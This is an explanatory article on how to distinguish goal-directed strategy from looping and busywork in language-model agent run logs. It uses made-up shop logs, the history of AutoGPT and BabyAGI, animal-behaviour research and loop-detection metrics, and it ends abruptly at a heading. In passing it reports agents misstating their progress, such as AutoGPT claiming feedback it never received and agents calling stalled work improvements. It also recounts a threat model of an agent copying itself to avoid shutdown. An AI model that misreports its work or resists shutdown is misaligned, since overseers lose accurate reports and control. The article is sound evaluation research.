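# Telling goal-directed strategy from looping in the run logs of language-model agents

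## What a run log records and how agents came to be known for looping

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) a goal and a set of tools, and lets it choose one action after another. Such agents browse the web, write and run code, and deal with customers. Every attempt at a task is called a run, and its run log records the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls, what the tools returned and the outcome. Developers and researchers read these logs to find out how an agent reached its result.

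One question for readers of a run log is whether the agent was actually pursuing its goal. An agent with a consequentialist strategy chooses actions for their expected effect on the goal, and changes them when that expected effect changes. In many logs, the agent instead repeats an action that returns what it already had (looping), or adds, rewords and reorders tasks without carrying them out (task-list churn), or does many different things with no discernible bearing on the goal (aimless activity). At a glance, the agent looks busy in all three cases, and a single run can mix strategy with any of them.

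### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory and turns the text into actions. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave an early step-by-step account of this process in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, based on four agents they built at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt with the goal and the available actions. The model may write some reasoning before it outputs an action. The scaffold carries out the action, for example by running a command on a virtual machine, and adds the action and its result to the prompt. The model then uses this longer prompt to choose the next action. The cycle ends when the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

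Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the information in its prompt. The prompt's maximum length is called the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long runs exceed this limit. The simplest METR agent had room for about 32,000 tokens, and its scaffold dropped the earliest actions once the history no longer fit. *AgentBench* (2023), a test of 27 models in eight environments, allowed 3,500 tokens. Its scaffold kept the first message, cut the oldest of the others and left a notice of how many were missing. Scaffolds can also use context compression, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary.

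Any of these can remove the only line that recorded a failed attempt. An agent that then repeats the attempt may be acting sensibly on the evidence it has left, so a reader of the log needs to know what was still in the model's context at each step. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) examined 104 failed runs and listed lost context among the three main causes of failure, with an oversized web page as the example.

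### The parts of a log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, the execution is the cycle of acting and observing, and the outputs are the final submission and its grading. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also counts metadata such as timestamps, token usage and error codes as part of the log.

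In the made-up log below, an agent runs a small online shop. Its instructions are to bring the shop's balance to at least $500 by tonight, within eight steps. It has tools for checking the balance, publishing products, resizing images and keeping a task list.

| Step | Model's reasoning | Tool call | What the tool returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to know where the shop stands. | check balance | $460; a $48 payment for last week's order arrives today |
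| 2 | A new mug could bring in sales. | publish mug with cat.png | Error: image larger than 5 MB |
| 3 | I will publish the mug. | publish mug with cat.png | Error: image larger than 5 MB |
| 4 | Publishing the mug is the next step. | publish mug with cat.png | Error: image larger than 5 MB |
| 5 | I should organise my work better. | rename task "Publish mug" to "Launch mug (high priority)" | Task list saved |
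| 6 | The image is too large, so I will shrink it. | resize cat.png to 4 MB | Saved as cat-small.png |
| 7 | The smaller file should go through. | publish mug with cat-small.png | Published |
| 8 | I will see whether we reached the target. | check balance | $508; no mugs sold |

Grade: pass.

The instructions and tool descriptions are the inputs, the eight rows are the execution, and the closing balance and the grade are the outputs. The error at step 2 is an obstacle, meaning an event that blocks the means the agent was using. Steps 3 and 4 are looping. Step 5 is task-list churn, because the agent renames the task without getting the mug any closer to being on sale. Steps 6 and 7 are adaptation, because shrinking the image addresses the cause of the failure and serves the same goal.

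The $48 that raised the balance above $500 was on its way before the agent did anything, so an agent that had sent the failing command seven times would have received the same grade.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The reputation for looping goes back to two programs from the spring of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Kahn (2023), in the Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company called Significant Gravitas, put AutoGPT (then Auto-GPT) on the code-sharing site GitHub on March 30. Its goal was very open-ended. The early project page, *Auto-GPT*, described a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". The user typed in a role and some goals, and the model devised its own tasks. By default, the program waited for the user's approval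 before each action. A "continuous mode" removed the wait and came with a warning that the program might run forever. Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, published the start of one log from an agent with a goal about investing. The model wrote that it had to determine the current state of the financial market and would begin with a Google search.

Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, created BabyAGI. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered, Kahn reported, whether GPT-4 could run a whole company by itself. Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East that the design copied his own working day, in which he started on the first item of a to-do list, added items as they came up, and reordered the list at night. The program repeated this cycle without end. It took the first task, asked the model to complete it, and stored the result in a database. Then it asked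 the model for new tasks based on that result, and asked it again to reorder the list.

So two of the three kinds of request in each cycle concerned the list itself. According to Kahn, Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses, so "completing" a task meant writing text about it. The makers of LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a later version of the program, warned that without tools it would produce a list of tasks and no concrete results. Some of the unproductive repetition in a BabyAGI log therefore comes from the scaffold and would remain even with a much better model.

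Users quickly noticed the looping. Avram Piltch tried both programs for Tom's Hardware in April 2023 and asked BabyAGI to choose and write five how-to articles about Windows 11. It listed five topics and wrote the first article, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. With its default objective, "Solve World Hunger", it changed its list of six tasks after every turn. The program seemed to Piltch to have no memory of what it had just done, and he stopped it by hand.

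AutoGPT did finish a job for Piltch, a three-page website, in about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. But the reasoning in a log is also text generated by the model, and it can describe events that never took place. At each step AutoGPT printed its thoughts, reasoning, plan and self-criticism. In one session it printed a plan to test a draft tutorial on a group of users, though it had no users. About ten seconds later it printed that it had refined the text "based on the feedback received", but the text had barely changed.

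By June the looping was common knowledge. The Oman Observer's *How could AI destroy humanity?*, a syndicated New York Times article, told general readers that systems like AutoGPT "tend to get stuck in endless loops". These were impressions from demonstrations and single sessions. Researchers published the first counts later that year, and the picture was more mixed. *AgentBench* found that running out of turns was the dominant reason for incomplete tasks, but that category includes both agents that repeated themselves and agents that simply had not finished. Kinniment and colleagues examined 48 individual runs from four agents on twelve tasks. For one of the agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop. In one run, an agent created a working Bitcoin wallet and then got stuck in a loop looking for the wallet's credentials. Other runs failed without looping, because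 an agent made up an answer, browsed the wrong page or gave up after setbacks.

The METR team also set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. At that setting, the model is likely to repeat an action when its prompt has barely changed. Kinniment and colleagues thought the loops might be sensitive to small changes in temperature, fine-tuning (further training of the model) or scaffolding. Their figure is best read as describing one combination of model, scaffold and settings in 2023.

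Models have improved a great deal since then, but some still loop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that one model made exactly the same tool call three or more times in a row in 12.4% of its samples. Another model was more prone to repeat its reasoning, and in one run it kept restating that it was giving up.

### Why the final result does not settle the question

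The outcome of a run can't replace its log, because very different runs can end the same way. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on websites, agents failed 1,683 of 2,400 runs, and 878 of those failures reached the limit of 50 steps. Those 878 runs were not necessarily loops of the kind AutoGPT was known for. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a group of runs that hit the step limit without being stuck, because they involved long tasks such as collecting several invoice emails, downloading the attachments and writing one message. Other runs in the same work used up their planning turns because the agent could not tell which element it wanted on a partly masked screen. All of these runs scored zero or close to it.

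Run length is no better as a guide. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs of software-engineering agents, in which Mehtiyev and Assunção found that longer runs failed less often once they controlled for task difficulty. Without that control, longer runs appear to fail more often, as is widely reported, because agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often.

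Success is ambiguous too. The same paper cites *AgentLens*, which found that many passing runs succeeded through brittle trial and error and called them "Lucky Passes". Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the problem or may have copied the patch from the project's version history. Trials that score agents on the balance of a business account have the same problem. The imaginary shop passed its test because of a payment that was already due. Without that payment, an agent that had researched its customers, priced carefully and dropped whatever did not sell could still have ended the day at $460 and failed, because nobody happened to buy.

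A reader also can't rely on the agent's own account of its progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent repeatedly changed a system and judged each change. The agent called its change an improvement in every cycle, and evaluators that saw only the transcript accepted a substantial share of the cycles in which the real measurements had stalled or got worse. Tool results and events outside the transcript deserve more weight than the agent's commentary.

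*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes two short logs in which the agent has clicked the same link three times. In one, the agent repeats its reason for clicking and clicks the link a fourth time. In the other, it notes that nothing has happened and clicks a different link. The two histories are the same up to that point, so a reader could not have predicted from the repetition alone which agent would adapt.

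### Why the distinction matters

For people who debug agents, failing to tell strategy from looping mostly wastes time and money. Each cycle requires at least one call to a model, and Kahn warned in April 2023 that programs like AutoGPT could quickly run up substantial bills. The right fix depends on the diagnosis. If the agent is making slow progress, a higher step limit will help. If it is looping because the record of its failed attempt has dropped out of the context window, a higher limit will only let it loop for longer, and the developer should fix the memory instead.

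Evaluators run agents on test tasks to find out what a model can do. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a low score may come from a limit of the model or from a clumsy scaffold, the program around the model. Only a limit of the model is likely to remain after the scaffold is rewritten. METR's researchers stated explicitly that the failures of their four agents put no upper bound on the risk from the underlying models.

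The distinction also matters for arguments about dangerous AI, many of which assume an agent that chooses means to achieve its goals. In the New York Times article, Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, argued that a system with a goal like "make some money" could end up breaking into banks, or copying itself when someone tried to switch it off. An agent that keeps repeating a failed action does not fit that argument, though it can still do damage. METR's researchers were testing for a set of abilities they called autonomous replication and adaptation, which requires a system to make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another. A bank statement is some evidence that a system can make money, but evidence that it can change a failing strategy has to come from the log of what it did after something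 went wrong.

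## Deciding what would count as strategy before reading the log

A reader who looks for a goal only after reading a log will usually find one. In the shop log, such a reader could mistake the three identical commands before step 5 for determination and the renamed task at step 5 for careful prioritising. It is safer to write down beforehand which goal the agent should be pursuing, normally the one in its instructions, and what the agent would do differently if it were not pursuing that goal.

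### What makes an action strategic

An action belongs to a consequentialist strategy if the agent would have been clearly less likely to take it had it expected a different effect on its goal. The test uses likelihood because language models choose their words partly at random. The difference in effect has to be large enough to matter, because an agent that publishes a mug expecting ten sales might sensibly still publish it if it expected only five. The most useful comparison is with the same agent expecting the action to achieve nothing.

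Steps 2 and 3 of the shop log contain the same command. At step 2 the agent had no reason to doubt it would work, but by step 3 the error message was in its prompt and the file was as large as before, so an agent choosing by expected effect would have done something else. If the error had been a brief server failure, sending the command again would have been reasonable. The reader therefore has to judge each action by what the agent could expect at the time. That expectation may be wrong. An agent that cuts its prices because it wrongly thinks its customers want bargains is still following a strategy, even if the strategy is bad.

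This makes strategy different from success. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In one of its tasks, a model takes imprecise measurements of some blocks and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. A model that measures badly will often choose the wrong blocks, even if it is using all the ability it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that an agent may fail consistently because its ability is limited, not because it lacks the goal.

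Strategy also differs from activity and from stated intention. At step 4 the agent correctly wrote that publishing the mug was the next step, then sent a command that could not publish it. The model's text is still useful because it can show what the agent expected. If the agent writes "The image is too large, so I will shrink it," a reader can check whether the next action addresses the stated cause.

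The definition concerns what the agent would have done in other circumstances, but a log records only what it did. The closest thing to a test within a single log is a point where circumstances changed while the agent was working. Rerunning the agent under changed conditions is a more direct test.

### Fixed ends and varying means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move straight towards their target when nothing is in the way, but the filings press forever against a card placed over the magnet, while Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". By this test, steps 3 and 4 of the shop log resemble the filings, and step 6 resembles Romeo.

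James knew that useful behaviour could also be automatic. People button their coats and play familiar pieces on the piano while thinking about something else. He also described an experiment on a headless frog. The frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if the experimenter has amputated that foot, it often uses the left one. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger took this as a sign of purpose, but James left open whether Pflüger was right.

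The American psychologist Edward Tolman made learning part of the test. According to a 1932 review of his *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, he defined purpose by persistence and "docility", meaning teachableness. Suppose the shop agent has five more products with oversized images. If it shrinks them all before uploading, it has learned from the mug, but if it runs into the same error five times, it has only persisted. This test is still easy to pass, since the reviewer thought even a Paramecium, a single-celled organism, could do so.

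The marine biologist E. S. Russell, in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (1945, reprinted in 2018), added that one sign of goal-directed action is that it normally stops when the goal is reached, even if someone else brings that about. A beetle struggling on its back stops struggling when an experimenter gives it something to cling to. Russell also collected examples of persistence without apparent intelligence. A pair of sparrows kept rebuilding their nest in his roof gutter, however often it was swept away. A woodpecker laid 71 eggs in 73 days because somebody kept taking them.

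Varying the means is not always a sign of intelligence either. Russell described how *Stentor*, another single-celled organism, responds to a stream of irritating particles. It bends away, then briefly reverses the water current around it, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. Russell regarded this as goal-directed and noted that the order can vary, but *Stentor* has only a few reactions. A scaffold with a fixed list of fallbacks, such as searching again, then opening the browser, then asking the user, could produce a very similar pattern in a log.

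The philosopher Ernest Nagel described these signs in general terms. According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel called behaviour plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to prevent the goal. Bedau's counterexample is a marble in a bowl. The marble ends up at the bottom wherever you release it and however you nudge it, so it passes both tests, yet it has no goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of each other. Bedau replied with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Temperature and gravity are independent, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

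A looping agent can behave like the marble. Suppose it goes back to checking the shop's balance after every error, search result and message. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to checking the balance, so a reader who inferred the goal from the log would conclude that the agent was doing well. Bedau makes the same point about faulty systems: if we identify a system's goal by the state it keeps returning to, a broken system will seem to be pursuing the wrong goal successfully. This is the strongest reason for fixing the goal in advance.

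Once the reader has named a goal, they can test it using Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. The goal is worth attributing if it improves the predictions. A reader could cover the shop log after the first error and guess what comes next. If they assume the agent is trying to reach $500, they would expect it to try a smaller image or a different product. If they make the simpler assumption that it repeats its last command, they would predict steps 3 and 4 correctly but get step 6 wrong, where assuming the goal gives a better prediction. Some goal-directedness scores quantify this comparison.

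### Telling goal-directed action from habit

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects food or because pressing has become automatic, and the behavior looks the same either way. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished the two by changing how much the rats wanted the food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind without requiring a press. Then they conditioned one group to dislike the food it had pressed for and a control group to dislike the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, the first group pressed less than the control group.

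The lever delivered no food in this final test, so the rats had to rely on what they already expected it to bring. If it had delivered food, they could have learned from each unpleasant mouthful to stop pressing. The control group had acquired a similarly strong aversion to the free food, so aversion alone could not explain the difference between the groups.

The same test can also reveal habits. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe an experiment in which animals trained long after they had mastered the task kept working for food they no longer wanted. Another test, contingency degradation, changes the connection between the action and the reward. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it as giving the animal the reward whether or not it presses. An animal that had been pressing to get the food then presses less.

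*GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises two criteria from Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson. The belief criterion requires an agent to show that it knows how its behaviour leads to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires it to show that it wants the outcome. Contingency degradation mainly tests the belief, and devaluation tests the desire.

Both kinds of change can happen during an agent's run. If the shop's owner writes that she no longer wants to sell mugs, publishing one loses its value. If the agent learns that the owner will top up the balance to $500 tonight whatever it does, its sales no longer affect whether it meets the target. In either case, the most informative action is the first one after the news, before any tool has returned an error. An agent that stops only when the shop rejects the mug may just be reacting to the rejection.

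An agent that carries on after news that its goal has lost its value may still be acting strategically. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) examined experiments in which people pressed keys to earn snacks, ate one of the snacks until they were full, and then often kept pressing for it. Other researchers had called this habit, but the participants did not have to eat what they earned, and some may have wanted the food for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues repeated the experiment with money, so that continuing to press for the devalued outcome meant a loss. Apparent habits then became much rarer, and were more common among participants who had misunderstood the instructions. A log reader should check that the news was clear and still in the agent's context, and that the agent had no other reason to continue, such as an instruction to finish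 every task on its list.

### The wasp that did not always loop

The best-known story about mindless repetition is about a digger wasp called *Sphex*. She drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In a version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, she did this forty times. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

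Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the original evidence was mixed. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. He also tested a second colony, where the first wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three trials and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. George and Elizabeth Peckham, who studied an American species, had to move one wasp's prey four times before she skipped the inspection, and seven times on another day. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although it appears in the same paragraph as Fabre's in the book he seems to have used.

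The most systematic test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey up to fifteen times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Some of the repetition may have been useful. Walter Teschner observed that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round so that they can pull the caterpillar in after them.

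Readers of agent logs can make the same mistakes. A repeated call may have a purpose, such as checking whether an upload has finished. The verdict can also depend on how long the observation lasts. In some studies, wasps changed their behaviour only after twenty repetitions. Similarly, if the shop log had ended at step 4, the agent would have looked incapable of solving the problem it solved two steps later. One striking AutoGPT session also can't establish how the underlying model usually behaves, just as Fabre's first colony could not represent every digger wasp.

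### Signs of strategy and their rivals

An agent may act as if it were following a strategy for other reasons. One is habit, which for a language model can mean that an action already in the prompt makes the same action more likely. The model may also be imitating its training text, in which people usually respond to a given error with a given fix. A scaffold rule may force the action, the agent may have forgotten an earlier step that dropped out of the context, or it may have been lucky.

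| Sign | What strategy predicts | What else could produce it | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | After an obstacle, the agent changes its means to suit the cause. | Imitation of a standard fix; a scaffold rule that switches tools after any error; chance | Different causes lead to different changes, and the agent skips a familiar fix that cannot work here. |
| Persistence | The agent keeps trying while the goal is open and it still has a promising way to reach it. | Habit; forgetting earlier failures; a scaffold rule that tells the model to continue | The earlier failures are still in context, and the agent stops when it learns that the goal is impossible or cancelled. |
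| Resource accumulation | The agent gathers money, files or access that it needs later. | Chance, such as a payment already due; imitation of business writing; an automatic purchase by the scaffold | The gain depends on the agent's actions, the agent uses it for the goal, and gathering stops when there is enough. |
| Dropping a useless means | The agent stops using a tool or object once it can no longer help. | Forgetting that it exists; a scaffold rule that blocks repeated calls; chance | The means is still available and in context, and the agent takes it up again if it becomes useful. |
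| Stopping when done | The agent stops once the goal is reached, even if someone else reached it. | A step limit; imitation of the way finished tasks usually end; forgetting what remains | The agent stops early if the goal is met early, and continues past a natural ending if it is not. |

The shop agent's most strategic-looking action was shrinking an image at step 6, after an error about image size. This is weaker evidence of strategy than it seems, because shrinking the image is the standard fix for that error and the model will have seen it many times in training. The action could still be strategic, since people also learn most of their solutions from others. To find out, we would need to know whether the agent would still shrink the image if that could not help, for instance because the shop accepted only original files. We also can't tell from the end of the log whether the agent would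 stop when it was done, because it used all eight steps the run allowed.

Everitt and colleagues tested persistence by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell when it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again, and the researchers took starting again as a natural sign of goal-directedness. They also counted how often a model measured a single block before giving its estimate. Each further measurement adds less information, so a high count might show effort. But they acknowledged that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, and that the count can't be used to tell habit from deliberate behaviour. Rebuilding a tower requires a sequence of different actions, so simple repetition is a less likely explanation for it, though a model might also rebuild because people in stories do.

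Removing the reason for an action can reveal more about an agent than watching it succeed. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Then the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the rest were towards the key. So the agent mostly ignored the useless key but was still somewhat drawn to it. The runs with the door could not have revealed this, because in those runs the agent needed the key to reach the goal.

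### Judging episodes instead of whole runs

An agent can act strategically for ten steps but not for a thousand. Suppose that at each step it has a 1% chance of losing sight of its goal and that it never recovers. It will get through ten steps about 90% of the time, but through a thousand only about once in 23,000 attempts. Real agents sometimes recover, as the shop agent did at step 6, so a long run is likely to contain some stretches where the agent acts strategically and others where it doesn't.

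Experiments on much shorter tasks also show differences of degree. In the grid tests by Arghal and colleagues, the share of optimal moves fell steadily as the distance to the goal grew, up to about 20 steps. This was partly because long distances occur in large grids, which are harder anyway. Distance had a significant effect of its own only in the larger grids. Everitt and colleagues found that most models could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was their only task, but did much worse when the estimate was part of a larger task, so they were not fully using an ability they had.

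An agent can also serve a subgoal well while no longer pursuing the main goal. The shop agent might publish the mug and then spend the evening improving photographs of products that nobody is looking at. It picks the right tool for each photograph and responds sensibly to every error, but the balance doesn't change. Its actions now depend on their expected effect on the photographs rather than on the $500. A single label for the run would leave out either its strategic pursuit of the subgoal or its neglect of the main goal.

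The episode should therefore be the unit to judge. An episode is a stretch of consecutive steps with one immediate aim, during which nothing happens that should change what the agent expects its actions to do. A new episode begins when the agent turns to another aim or plan, or when a result gives it reason to expect a different effect. These boundaries follow from the definition of strategy, because an agent that acts on expected effects may have to change course at these points.

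The shop log has six episodes. The agent checks the balance at step 1 and makes a reasonable first attempt to publish the mug at step 2. The error changes what the agent should expect, so steps 3 and 4, which are the loop, form a new episode. Step 5 is the renamed task. Steps 6 and 7 are the repair, which counts as one episode because shrinking the image and publishing it are parts of the same plan. At step 8 the agent checks the balance again.

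For each episode, the reader should ask whether the actions depended on their expected effect on the immediate aim, and separately whether that aim served the goal in the instructions. Steps 6 and 7 probably pass both tests, since a new mug could have brought in sales even though none came, but there is some doubt about whether the agent was imitating. The evening of photo editing passes only the first test. Some episodes contain nothing that would distinguish strategy from the other explanations. The balance check at step 1 is one of these, since a sensible agent would begin with it, and so would an agent that begins every run that way. The reader should record such an episode as undecided, even when the run as a whole passed.

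## Detecting repeated actions automatically

Looping is easier to find with a program than the other ways an agent can look busy without pursuing its goal, because a computer can compare each step of a log with all the earlier ones. Developers call such a program a scanner. It can apply a fixed rule or pass the log to a language model with instructions. A fixed rule takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but researchers use different rules, and the choice of rule changes the number of loops counted.

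### Two definitions of a loop

*TIDE* (2026), which proposes a set of measures for how agents improve during a run, treats a run as a path through states. A state is the condition of the agent's environment, such as which products a shop has on sale. Each action is one step on the path. A cycle is a stretch of the path that ends in the state where it began and contains no smaller cycle. An action that leaves the state unchanged is a cycle of length one.

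A single cycle doesn't count as a loop, since an agent may have to go back to where it was before it can try another route. A loop is a cycle that immediately repeats the cycle before it, with the same states and the same actions in the same order. The measure is then:

loop ratio = number of actions in loops ÷ total number of actions

Suppose the shop agent publishes a mug, withdraws it, publishes it again and withdraws it again. The first two actions form a cycle and the last two repeat it, so the loop ratio is 2/4.

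Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, compare calls and results instead of states. Let x(t) stand for the tool call at step t together with what the tool returned. Then:

flag(t) = 1 if x(t) = x(i) for some earlier step i, and 0 otherwise

The rule ignores differences in spacing and argument order between calls, but the returned text must match exactly. The earlier step can be anywhere in the run. A run with at least one flagged step counts as looping, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that loop.

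The loop ratio is the share of actions that were part of a loop, while the loop rate is the share of runs that contained at least one repeat. In one setting that Chen and colleagues tested, 57.3% of runs looped, but only about a quarter of the steps were repeats.

Both definitions cover steps 3 and 4 of the shop log, where the agent sent the failing command again. They exclude step 5, because renaming a task was a new call and changed the task list. They also exclude step 8, which repeats the balance check from step 1, because the balance had risen from $460 to $508 by then.

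### One log, three results

The definitions disagree about the next log, which is also made up. The agent is looking for a customer's order.

| Step | Tool call | What the tool returned | In a loop (loop ratio) | Exact repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search orders for "Smith" | No orders found | | |
| 2 | search orders for "Smith" | No orders found | yes | yes |
| 3 | search orders for "Smith" | No orders found | yes | yes |
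| 4 | open returns policy | Text of the policy | | |
| 5 | open price list | 14 prices | | |
| 6 | open customer messages | 3 messages | | |
| 7 | open stock list | 14 products | | |
| 8 | search orders for "Smith" | No orders found | | yes |
| 9 | open shipping rates | Table of rates | | |
| 10 | open sales report | Sales for the month | | |

All ten calls only read information and leave the shop unchanged, so each is a cycle of length one. Steps 2 and 3 repeat the cycle just before them. Step 8 doesn't count because it follows a different cycle, the stock list, so the loop ratio is 2/10. The exact-repeat rule checks each call against all earlier ones in the run and flags steps 2, 3 and 8.

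The loop ratio of 2/10 depends on what counts as the state. *TIDE* identified states by exact text match in its text-based environments. If the state is whatever text the agent saw last, the first search takes the agent from its opening screen to "No orders found". Step 2 is then the first cycle and only step 3 repeats one, so the ratio falls to 1/10. Anyone who publishes a loop ratio should also say how they identified states.

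A third rule comes from OpenHands, an open-source platform for agents that write software. According to Chen and colleagues, its stuck detector triggers when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row. In the ten-step log, this happens three times in a row and then again at step 8, so the detector does not trigger. If it counted repeats anywhere in the run, it would trigger at step 8. A high threshold makes sense for a detector that can interrupt a working agent. A reader of finished logs can use a more sensitive rule, because a false alarm only means spending time looking at the step.

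None of the three can explain why the agent searched again at step 8. It may have forgotten its first three searches, or it may have been checking whether an order had arrived in the meantime.

### How often agents loop

*TIDE* measured the loop ratio of 17 models in five text environments. In BlocksWorld the agent rearranges stacks of blocks, in FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sudoku it fills in a number puzzle. AlfWorld consists of household chores, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all actions:

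| Environment | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 51.0 | 15.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FrozenLake | 63.3 | 32.0 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AlfWorld | 10.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WebShop | 17.5 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

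The strongest models hardly looped at all. Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones from the same family, but in FrozenLake the larger of the two Qwen models in the table looped slightly more than the smaller one. Looping also varied by environment. Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never looped in AlfWorld, but more than a third of its actions in WebShop were loops.

A loop ratio near zero is weak evidence that an agent is making progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.0% in WebShop but completed only 43.2% of the tasks, and GLM-4-32B had the same ratio in AlfWorld but completed only 37.9%. *TIDE* concludes that avoiding loops is necessary but not sufficient for efficient improvement during a run. Its results support "not sufficient" better than "necessary". In FrozenLake, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct spent 37.7% of its actions in loops and still solved 61% of the puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B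 spent 5.4% in loops and solved 12%.

The loop ratio can be computed from a log alone, so *TIDE* also applied it to existing logs of agents that operate phones and computers through screenshots. Two screenshots counted as the same state if an image model rated them at least 0.999 similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a loop ratio of 1.4% in OSWorld, a test on desktop computers, and 21.6% in a similar test on Windows. For four of the five agents examined more closely in OSWorld, clicks made up roughly half of the looping actions. *TIDE* suggests that these agents had trouble locating the right spot on the screen. An agent that keeps missing a button may have a good plan, and in that case the developer would need to improve its clicking accuracy.

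### Loops after context compression

Chen and colleagues studied how looping changes when a scaffold shortens the agent's history. Their main test was CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. In one task, the agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, and the search returns the one at row 3, column 0. The agent should then mark that server as visited, but instead it repeats the search twice and gets the same server each time.

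The main agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. With its full history in the prompt, it looped in 29.0% of runs. When the scaffold replaced older steps with a summary each time the history passed 4,096 tokens, the loop rate rose to 57.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it reached 64.7%.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less overall but was also sensitive to compression. Only the longer runs triggered a summary, and long runs contain more loops anyway, so the fairest comparison uses the same tasks in both settings. On the 139 tasks where compression occurred, Gemini looped in 33.1% of runs without compression and 61.9% with it. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, looping in about 44% of runs with or without compression.

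Forgetting explains part of the increase, but not all of the looping. Chen and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that an agent is much more likely to repeat a call once the record of it is gone. Of all compressed runs, 57.3% looped. This total is made up of 25.2% in which the agent repeated a call that was still in its prompt word for word, and 32.1% in which the scaffold had already summarised every call the agent repeated.

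An agent is clearly ignoring evidence it has only if it repeats a call still visible in its prompt. The exact-repeat rule can't identify these cases because it compares each step with the complete log rather than with the model's prompt at that step. To find them, the reader needs a log that also records when the context was compressed and what the summary contained.

Adding a record of past actions to the agent's summaries did not eliminate looping. Chen and colleagues tried either a list of every call the agent had made or a ledger of the actions it had tried. Qwen3-8B often failed to use this information and still looped in 52.0% of runs with the list and 62.7% with the ledger.

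### Looping and failure

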